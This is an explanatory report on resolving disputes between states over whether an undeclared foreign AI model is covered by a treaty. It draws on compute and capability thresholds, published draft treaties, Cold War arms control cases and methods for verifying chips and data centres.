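# Resolving disputes between states over whether a foreign AI model falls under a treaty

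## What the dispute is about and what kind of treaty it assumes

A coverage dispute is a disagreement between states over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model falls under a treaty that limits or supervises such models. No treaty of this kind is in force, but researchers have published drafts. Under the basic plan, states agree on a threshold, a measured value above which a model counts as covered. Each state then sends the treaty body a declaration, a formal notice of every covered model that it or a company under its jurisdiction has. Depending on the treaty, a declaration could lead to outside monitoring, a limit on further training, or an order to stop.

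The dispute begins when one state suspects that another has a model above the threshold and has not disclosed it. The state that raises the concern is the requesting state, and the state with the model is the requested state. The requested state may be cheating, but it may also have measured its model in good faith and found it just under the threshold, or it may read the definition differently. A lot depends on how the parties defined the threshold.

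### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A treaty could define which models it covers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For today's language models, engineers use the rule of thumb that training compute is about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. With 16 trillion tokens, the total drops to 9.6 × 10^24. If the treaty's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, it covers only the first model, even though users probably couldn't tell the two apart.

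Compute has practical advantages. A developer can calculate how much a training run will use before it starts, and other states might be able to track the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very large runs need.

The counting rules cause more trouble than the arithmetic. Companies usually keep training a model after the first run, by fine-tuning it or improving it by trial and error on tasks with a reward, so a treaty needs a rule for counting this later training. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sample treaty on the website of a book that argues for a halt to advanced AI, sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run and a lower limit of 10^23 for post-training, which means any training run after the initial one. Further training of a model that predates the treaty also counts as post-training. Chips can do the same job with coarser or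 finer numbers, so two honest engineers could report different totals for the same run. To prevent this, the draft counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

A compute threshold also becomes outdated, because improvements in methods and data let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of compute each year. A threshold that covered only the most powerful models when the parties signed would, some years later, exclude models just as powerful as those that were trained with less compute.

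The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of performance on agreed tests. It directly measures what governments worry about, and it applies however few resources the developer used to reach that level. But a test score is hard to define in a treaty because it depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, and testers who put little effort into this will get a low score.

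Scores also vary by chance. Suppose the test has 200 tasks, the line is at 100, and a model has an even chance of solving each task. The standard deviation of its score is the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 7 tasks, so the same model could easily score 95 one day and 104 the next. Real models' scores should usually vary less, because they nearly always solve some tasks and almost never solve others. Averaging over repeated tests also reduces the variation. Fewer models near the line are then in doubt, but some still are, and the parties still have to agree on how many attempts to allow and how to combine them.

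### The published drafts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the fullest draft treaty so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They aim to stop states and companies from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

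Scher and colleagues propose two compute thresholds. States would prohibit any new training above 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and the coalition's authorities would monitor it. Smaller training runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. These thresholds are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider a threshold that is too high a much worse mistake than one that is too low. They also expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to become more capable, potentially much more, even before an agreement takes effect, so their proposal lets the parties change the thresholds later.

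Low compute thresholds leave many models close to the threshold. Scher and colleagues note that only some models have confident compute estimates, because public data is lacking. For a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of five is enough to put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

Most of the checking in this draft concerns chips. States would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster is a poor way to break the ban. The same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks. The chip limit therefore works fairly well for enforcing the ban but does very little to enforce the approval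 requirement, and unreported runs of 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP seem a more likely source of disputes.

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members and room for others later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. They keep the council small because an agreement that few parties can amend can change quickly, and because they think any agreement depends on the two countries' consent. But if the United States and China are the requesting and requested states in a coverage dispute, a two-member council has no third member to break a tie.

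The If Anyone Builds It draft is separate from the one by Scher and colleagues. Its compute limits are similar, but its bodies look more like those of existing treaties. All member states would sit in a conference that meets at least once a year. Between meetings, an executive council of 15 would take decisions, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Each member would have one vote, and a simple majority could approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit at another state's request). A technical secretariat of permanent expert staff would do the monitoring. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds for thirty days, after which the council would have to agree. The drafters say they are not policymakers and call their numbers guesses.

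Two of their provisions bear directly on disputes. States must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, but the agency keeps this information from other states unless it finds a violation. So a state could become alarmed about a foreign model that has already been reported to the agency. The agency can also order a pause if its monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. The treaty otherwise relies on compute thresholds, and it sets no numerical threshold for capability.

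Still, both drafts rely mainly on compute, which makes their disputes easier to settle than they might be. A past run used chips, drew power, and left software logs, so an inspector with full access could settle most disputes about how much compute it took, leaving only arguments over the counting rules. Full access helps less with a capability threshold, because two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about what it can do if one finds a better way to prompt it.

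### What governments have agreed

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and later events give little reason to disagree. The closest thing to a first step is a pair of arrangements from Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China's commerce ministry treats them as part of the trade negotiations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a ministry spokesperson placed the first session inside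 that month's round of economic consultations.

The incident channel is not yet well defined. The White House gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Agreeing on that threshold is a smaller version of the coverage problem. It should be easier, because it concerns events that have already happened rather than the capabilities of a model that one side has never seen, but the two governments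 have not yet done it.

Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November, describes the November round as still to come, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as the 27th. Both predate the meeting, so neither reports a result. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. For anyone who wants a capability threshold, this is probably the most useful of the outcomes he hoped for, because states that have never compared their testing methods are unlikely to accept each other's scores.

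Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

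According to VOA, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he said the technology needs watching. A secretariat with the power to test American models or send inspectors to American data centres would surely count as such regulation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. The current arrangements, as the two governments have described them, do not oblige either one to declare a model, so neither can yet accuse the other of failing to do so.

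### State A, State B and Model M

No treaty is in force, so there are no real coverage disputes yet, and the following sections use an invented one. Its states do not represent real countries, and its thresholds do not come from any published draft.

State A and State B belong to a treaty that covers any model able to solve at least 50% of a sealed set of 200 tasks. The tasks are sealed, or kept secret, so that developers can't train their models on the answers. The treaty also presumes that a model is covered if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. State B has a model, M, which it has not declared. State A suspects that M is above the threshold and wants the treaty body to act.

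The presumption determines which state has the burden of proof. If M took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it counts as covered unless State B can show that it solves fewer than 100 tasks. If M took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, no presumption applies, and State A needs other evidence that M is capable enough to be covered. In both cases the test decides coverage, so a weak model falls outside the treaty even if training it took a lot of compute, and a strong model falls inside even if training it took little.

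This treaty is deliberately harder to apply than either published draft, because it raises both sorts of question. The two states may disagree about M's training compute. For example, State A might infer 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from what it knows of the data centre, while State B's logs add up to 9 × 10^24. They may also agree on the compute but disagree about the score.

Because the tasks are sealed, State B can get an official result for M only by letting whoever holds the tasks test the model, which a state with a valuable model will hesitate to do. It can test M on similar-looking problems of its own, but an honest State B could conclude from those tests that M solves 45% of such problems, decide not to declare M, and turn out to be wrong.

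## Three kinds of disagreement, and how arms control treaties met them

In that example, State B is wrong about a measured value. The two states could also disagree about whether M exists, if State B says it has no such model. Or they could agree that M solves 110 tasks when it can run its own code and 90 when it can't, but disagree about which score counts under the treaty.

Each disagreement needs a different kind of answer. If State B denies that M exists, there is nothing to test until somebody gets access to data centres, records or staff. Once State B has produced the model, somebody has to run the sealed tasks on it. If the argument is about tools, rerunning the tasks will only give 110 and 90 again, so somebody with authority has to interpret the treaty.

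A difference between two estimates can involve two of these kinds of disagreement. State A estimated that training M took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and State B estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP. State A may have misjudged how heavily the chips were used, which would be an error of measurement. State B may also have left out the training it did after the main run, in which case the states disagree about what the treaty counts.

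A state that wants to delay can dispute one question at a time. State B could deny for a year that M exists, then admit that it does but dispute its score for another year, and then argue that the treaty excludes scores achieved with tools. An honest state might also change its position like this as it learns more, so the sequence doesn't prove bad faith. A treaty could limit the delay by requiring State B to state in its first reply whether it has the model, what the model scores under stated conditions, and any reason the definition would exclude it.

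### Hard cases for the definition

Questions of wording are hardest when the thing in dispute is newer than the definition. Trade lawyers face this problem with new products that no tariff schedule mentions. In arms control, the most detailed attempt to deal with it is the SALT II treaty (1979), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons.

Suppose State B has declared a general-purpose model, and a company then fine-tunes a copy of it for chemistry. State B says the old declaration is enough, but State A says the copy is a new model and needs its own. SALT II mostly handled such questions by type. If a country had tested one launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of such missiles. An equivalent rule for AI would apply the treaty to every fine-tuned version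 of a covered model. This rule is easy to apply and prevents State B from escaping the treaty by renaming a model, but it also covers a version that the company has cut down to do little except translate.

SALT II's rules for bombers had an exception for cases like the translator. An aircraft did not count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these features by national technical means, which are its own satellites and other intelligence collection. The Soviet Union agreed to add such features to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers, but in the 1980s the two governments were still arguing about whether some bombers of this type had really become tankers. A fine-tuned model would be harder to check because it has no physical features to photograph.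 A company can train a model to refuse chemistry questions, but a little more training may bring the ability back.

A second hard case is a system made of several models. Say State B has one model that solves 70 of the 200 tasks, mostly in biology, and another that solves 65, mostly in programming, with 20 tasks that both can solve. A small program that sends each task to the right model would solve 70 + 65 − 20 = 115, so the combined system would pass the line of 100 although neither model does alone. The treaty could require tests of the whole system as users receive it, but State B could then keep the two models in separate companies and leave users to combine them. SALT II forbade circumvention "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". A similar clause would let State A argue that State B was evading the treaty, but it would not specify which models the testers should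 combine.

A model may also cross the threshold only when it is given new tools. Suppose M solves 90 tasks when State B first tests it. A year later, a foreign company releases software that lets models check their own work, and with it M solves 115 without being retrained. SALT II defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" until it ran out of fuel, and an AI treaty could likewise fix a list of tools for the test. The results would be repeatable, but after a year or two the testers would be measuring M in a setup nobody uses. If the treaty instead allowed the best tools available at the time of the test, a model could become covered without its owner doing anything, and the owner would need some time to declare it. Fixing the list and updating it every year is probably the most workable compromise.

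### The Backfire bomber

Backfire is NATO's name for the Tupolev Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that entered production in the 1970s. SALT II limited each side's heavy bombers and long-range missile launchers to a combined total of 2,400, falling to 2,250. It listed the existing heavy bombers by name, leaving out the Backfire, and also counted any future type that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission at least as well as those on the list. The parties left the criteria for that comparison to their joint commission.

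The dispute over the Backfire bomber was about how much fuel it could carry, and therefore whether it could reach the United States. Nobody doubted that it existed, since an American satellite had photographed it outside its factory in August 1969, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. In 1976 the CIA and the State Department put its range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles, and the US Air Force put it at 5,400. The higher estimates assumed that fuel filled most of the available space inside the aircraft and that its aerodynamics were the best possible. An intelligence officer wrote at the time that the starting assumptions largely determined the answer.

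After the Cold War the true figure turned out to be about 3,700 nautical miles, so the Air Force's estimate had been too high by almost half. Two British aviation journalists had done much better by tracing a grainy magazine photograph and working out the volume of the fuel tanks. They estimated 50 tonnes of fuel, and in 1992 a fact sheet from the manufacturer gave 54. People could make good estimates without access to the aircraft, but they couldn't prove them to an opponent in time to matter.

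Even knowing the bomber's true range would not have settled how to classify it, because it could refuel in the air. All the Backfires seen by 1976 had refuelling probes, and a refuelled Backfire could reach many American targets. But the Soviet Union had few tankers and showed no sign of building more. This is the hard case of the new tool, in which whether the same machine meets the definition depends on what its owner connects it to.

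The two governments avoided the question by leaving the Backfire out of SALT II's totals and dealing with it in a side statement. A US message of February 1979, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership*, quotes the Soviet draft. In it, the Soviet Union called the Backfire a medium-range bomber and promised not to give it the ability to strike US territory, by in-flight refuelling or any other means, and not to raise the production rate. The United States also wanted a figure for that rate, partly because the Senate would have to approve the treaty. On 16 June 1979, two days before the treaty was signed, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev handed the statement to President Carter and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year.

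The settlement relied on the aircraft's production rate, which the United States could roughly count, instead of its range, which the United States could not measure. Disputes continued, but they were smaller. The Space Review reports that American photo interpreters estimated production at 30.5 aircraft in the year to July 1983. In a list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record in 1984, a critic claimed 32 to 36 a year. Temporary deployments to Arctic bases caused more concern. In a partly declassified White House directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), the US government judged them inconsistent with the Soviet promise.

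State B could offer a similar bargain by promising not to train M further or connect it to certain tools, without conceding that M falls under the treaty. State A might accept if it cared more about the capabilities M could gain than about those it has today.

### The SS-25 missile

The parties to SALT II tried to avoid a repeat of the Backfire argument by using exact numbers to define a new type of missile. The Carter administration first wanted to ban all new types of intercontinental missile, but the Soviets refused, according to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article in the CIA's files. The two sides agreed to allow one new type each. A missile counted as new if it differed from every missile tested before May 1979 in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the weight of everything the rocket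 delivers: the warheads, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

The Soviet negotiators had asked for permission to reduce these measurements by up to 20%. The February 1979 message rejected this on the grounds that it would allow a broad range of new designs to be treated as existing ones.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union tested two missiles, the SS-24 and the SS-25. It said the SS-25 was a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s, and so did not count as the one new type it was allowed. The 5% rule required the SS-13 to have at least 95% of the SS-25's throw-weight, but the US government believed it had only about half. According to *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, another press report, the Soviets replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13.

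Both governments knew what 5% meant, but they had never agreed on the starting value. The data they exchanged with SALT II listed the numbers of launchers and bombers but not throw-weights. An AI treaty that exempted small changes to existing models would have the same weakness unless it recorded those models' scores when it came into force.

The White House also argued that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it was an existing type. The treaty prohibited a missile of an existing type from carrying a single warhead that weighed less than half its throw-weight, which made it harder to keep spare capacity for more warheads later. By American figures, the SS-25's warhead was too light. A requesting state can prepare a second argument in case the other state changes its defence, but the American one, like the first, depended on measurements that the Soviet Union did not accept.

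Better measurements were hard to get because the Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification and did not specify which data had to stay readable. Both countries wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and a more specific rule would have forced the United States to reveal what it could intercept, according to *SALT Shakers*, an article from the time.

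The two governments discussed the SS-25 in their joint commission without reaching agreement. In December 1985 the White House declared the missile a prohibited second new type. It called this a violation of a "political commitment", because the United States never ratified SALT II and each country observed it only as long as the other did. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* reported that a Soviet spokesman denied any breach, and the Soviet Union kept deploying the missile. No neutral body ever ruled on which government was right.

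START I, the 1991 treaty that followed, filled some of the gaps. The parties exchanged technical data on their missiles before signing, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* describes. Under the *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol*, a country had to conduct two flight tests of each new type that it had announced in advance. If the other side disputed a notified throw-weight, that figure counted until the joint commission resolved the dispute. Such a default keeps the treaty working during a dispute, but applied to Model M, it would also mean that State B's own score stands for as long as State B can prolong the discussion. The presumption in State A and State B's treaty works the other way for models above its compute line.

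### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States first told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a violation. Russia said it had looked into the matter and considered the case closed, according to an early Arms Control Association report. At that stage the US government had not publicly said which missile it meant.

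The fullest American account is a 2018 briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia admitted the missile existed only after the United States published its designation, 9M729, and then said that it could not reach the banned ranges. The dispute thus took years to move from existence to measurement. The United States may have contributed to the delay. Coats complained that Russia kept demanding information to find out how the Americans had detected the missile. That is a good reason for withholding details, but it is hard for a state to answer a charge about a missile that its accuser won't name.

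Coats also described how Russia used the treaty's wording. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile at longer ranges from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, he said, and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. The tests showed a longer-range missile on a mobile launcher only when taken together, and only if the missile was the same in both.

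At a Russian display for journalists and foreign military officers on 23 January 2019, General Mikhail Matveevsky said that the missile's maximum range was 480 km and that exercises in 2017 had confirmed this, according to AFP's *Russia says range of disputed missile is allowed under INF treaty* (2019). The visitors saw launch canisters but no missile, according to The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System*, which also called it odd that Russia would develop a longer missile with a larger launcher but a shorter range than its predecessor.

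US Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson replied the next day that a static display cannot show how far a missile flies, according to NTD's *US Rejects Russia’s ‘Proof’ of Compliance With Arms Treaty* (2019). She was right, because a canister sets an upper limit on the size of the missile inside it, but range also depends on the engine, the fuel and the flight path. The American evidence was also weak, since Coats's public statement gave no dates or exact distances for individual flights. Other countries therefore had to decide which government to trust.

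The United States left the treaty in August 2019, ending the limits on all the missiles it covered, and gave the disagreement about one missile as its reason. On 18 August, the United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk missile that the treaty would have banned (Reif and Bugos 2019, *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*).

### What the joint commissions could do

The Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for SALT II, consisted of American and Soviet delegations. Under the treaty, they were to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They could also agree on procedures for dismantling weapons, and kept the agreed count of each side's forces up to date. Each side gave information voluntarily. The commission had no inspectors, no laboratory, and no neutral member to break a tie. The INF Treaty's Special Verification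 Commission was also a meeting of the parties and could not rule against one of them.

Such a commission works best on questions of wording, because two governments that wrote a rule can agree to clarify it. In June 1985, during some of the worst years for compliance disputes, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a common understanding on operating air defence radars during missile defence tests. They did so without agreeing on whether the Soviet Union had broken the older rule. The White House still thought it probably had, but said the new text might prevent future concerns.

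The Federation of American Scientists (1984) wanted to handle the SS-25 in the same way, arguing that the case needed tough private negotiation about how SALT II's terms applied to Soviet activities and that public accusations would not help. *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the commission, similarly finds that it was active under Carter and that public charges of cheating limited its usefulness in Reagan's first term. Quieter talks might well have helped, but they could not have provided measurements of the SS-13. Unless the Soviet Union chose to hand over convincing test data, the delegations could only repeat their own figures to each other.

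A neutral fact-finder could have helped more with disagreements over measurement. It could have examined old SS-13 test records under rules protecting other secrets, or asked Russia to fly a 9M729 while inspectors checked how much fuel was on board. The fuel check matters because a country can easily fly a missile short of its full range. It is doubtful that the Soviet or Russian government would have agreed.

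States seem to prefer that an institution do the inspecting when the inspection is adversarial. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. But among the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation, institutions did the inspecting in nine. The sample is small, and challenge inspections appear mainly in treaties with many members, which usually have an institution already. Still, the pattern counts against the two-member Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, which would work much like the Standing Consultative Commission.

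### Where the comparison with a model fails

It is harder to establish that a model exists than that a bomber does. A country has to park bombers somewhere and fly missiles to test them, and satellites can watch both. A finished model is a file that fits on a few storage drives, and its developer can test it without leaving the building. An article in War on the Rocks on verifying AI limits points out that training clusters are still large physical sites that use a lot of power. This helps in finding where a state trained M, but is of little help in finding where the copies are now.

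State B could also show inspectors a weaker model and call it M. A country can try this with a missile too, but it has to build the substitute. Testers could confirm that they are testing the model State B declared by computing a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the file changes. They couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether State B's companies are using a different model.

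In some ways M is easier to measure than the Backfire. The US Air Force never got to fly the bomber, whereas testers with a copy of M can run all 200 tasks many times at modest cost. But a bomber's range can be calculated from its fuel, weight and drag, which is why two journalists with a photograph could get close to the actual figure. Nobody can calculate M's score that precisely from its size and training compute.

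The Backfire bargain would also be harder to repeat in full. The limit of 30 aircraft a year was meaningful because bombers are built slowly, in factories that are visible. Copying M takes minutes, so a limit on the number of copies would in practice have to be a limit on the chips that run them.

Finally, a late answer is much less useful for an AI model than for a bomber. The Soviet Union built Backfires for more than twenty years and Russia still flies them, so their true range was still worth knowing in 1992. If the treaty body took five years to decide whether M was above the threshold, State B would probably have replaced M several times.

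## What a state can know about a foreign model, and how much suspicion should open a case

A late answer about M is of little use, so State A will want to raise its concern early, using whatever it can learn from abroad. How much it can learn depends mainly on whether and how State B's company has released the model. Some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. A developer can also restrict a model to its own staff or its government.

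### Published weights, public services and internal models

If the company has published M's weights, State B can't deny that M exists, and State A can test it without asking permission, as national testing institutes already do with foreign models. The treaty body can run the 200 sealed tasks on its own computers, so the company never sees them. State A can also put a lot of effort into elicitation, including further training. State B may then object that a model State A has retrained is no longer M, and having the weights doesn't settle that question because it depends on how the model is defined.

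A public service is less informative. State A can see that State B has some model, but it can't tell which model is answering, because the company may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, or replace the model overnight. A high score is also stronger evidence than a low one. If State A sends in 200 similar tasks and gets 110 correct answers, the service is probably running something capable enough to be covered. If it gets 80, the company may have set the service to refuse some questions, or to use less computing on each one than M could use. Nobody can use the sealed tasks for this, because sending them to the service would reveal them to the company.

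When a company uses M only internally, outsiders can't test it and can't be sure it exists. The treaty most needs to handle this case, since a state that wants to hide a model has little reason to offer it to the public. Even a company that has released a model may have a stronger one that it hasn't. State A has only indirect evidence about an unreleased model, most of it about training compute.

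### Estimating training compute

A state can estimate a model's training compute well when the developer is open about the model's size and training data. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token applies only to the active parameters, so training took about 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10^24. The model is above the 10^24 limit in their draft and well below the 10^25 limit in State A and State B's treaty.

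Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high. With the weights, State A can avoid that mistake, because the files show how many parameters are active. They don't show how many tokens the developer used, so State A still has to rely on the company's figure. But it can calculate that DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP with this design, so the company would have had to understate its token count by a factor of three.

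If a model's details are undisclosed, State A has to guess both its parameter count and the amount of training data. If it thinks M has between 30 and 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 to 30 trillion tokens, the training compute could be anywhere from 1.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is too wide to show which side of the treaty's threshold M is on.

State A could start from the hardware instead. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. Suppose satellite pictures and shipping records suggest that State B ran 5,000 H100s for eight weeks. At half the rated speed, they would have done 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is State A's figure for M, and at 37% they would have done 9 × 10^24, which is State B's. The whole disagreement could therefore be about how efficiently the chips ran, which satellite pictures can't show. If most of the work used 8-bit numbers,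 the chips could have done up to twice as many operations.

Both methods can miss training that happens after the main run. DeepSeek later trained the base version of V3 further to make DeepSeek-R1, largely by trial and error with rewards. Scher and colleagues put R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and subtracting their estimate for V3 leaves several times 10^23 for the later training. That figure is rough because both estimates are rounded, but it is clearly more than the 10^23 that their draft allows for post-training. Here the model generates much of its own practice text, so there is no fixed collection of documents whose size an outsider could guess. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. A trillion such tokens would add roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a model like V3.

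Even a correct compute figure predicts a model's test score poorly, and the prediction gets worse over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

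### Data centres and chips

Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible even in publicly available satellite images. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 10,000 H100s usually also have substations and give off distinctive heat. State B could bury the power lines, but satellites would detect the digging. It could also put the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has the power supply, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter.

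They are much less sure about small sites. The table compares their judgements with the time each cluster would take to reach two thresholds, assuming 16-bit operations at half the rated speed.

| H100s at one site | How hard it is to find | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 6 hours | 2 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 weeks | 8 months |
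| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 8 months | 6 years |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could break the 10^24 FLOP ban in about three weeks, and nobody knows whether other states would find the site. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is easier to police because the same cluster would have to stay hidden for most of a year.

Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic, partly because they assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars on hiding its work. They think that searching for data centres may be effective above 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000. A cluster of that size needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres in the world already have more than 10 megawatts. State B could also link twenty such clusters and use them like one site with 100,000 chips. They argue that a government could afford this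 even if splitting the work cost 30% more. Scher helped produce both their figure of 50,000 and the later one of 10,000. Both are judgements, and the gap between them suggests that the true threshold is very uncertain.

Power use will also become a weaker clue. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the same training run would need about a tenth of the power.

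For these reasons they would rather track chips than look for buildings. Fewer than twenty plants make the advanced chips, and a treaty body could follow each chip from the plant to its data centre. The weak point is chips sold before tracking began. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 20 to 200 clusters of 5,000. Sales records also show only what a state could train, not what it did train. A company that bought 5,000 chips may be using them to answer customers' questions.

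In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view of all the methods a state can use without the other side's help. They think satellites and intelligence can show in broad terms what another country is investing in chips and power, but are of limited use for finding out what the chips compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite pictures as a supplement to other methods, since a state could build data centres underground or even underwater. They point out, though, that to build one underwater, a state might have to hire one of the few companies that have done so, and its employees could reveal the project.

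### Intelligence services and whistleblowers

If a developer uses a model only internally, the best hope of learning about it is through the people who help build it, and building a model still takes many people. In developers' own papers, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many construction workers, suppliers and maintenance staff. An intelligence service might recruit one of these people, intercept their messages or break into their computers. Some might also come forward on their own.

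Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective intelligence work and whistleblower programmes are. A government that expected leaks could give the work to a small group of carefully vetted people and watch them closely, and it might need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering. The main advantage of both methods is that states could use them now, whereas secure monitoring hardware still needs years of development.

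Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers both kinds of source. It has each party use its own national technical means, consistently with international law, and promise not to interfere with the other parties' collection or impede it with "deliberate concealment measures". SALT II had a similar rule about encrypted missile data, and the two sides argued over what it prohibited. The argument would be worse with AI because companies encrypt their models and keep their methods secret to prevent theft, which would give State B an innocent explanation for almost any secrecy.

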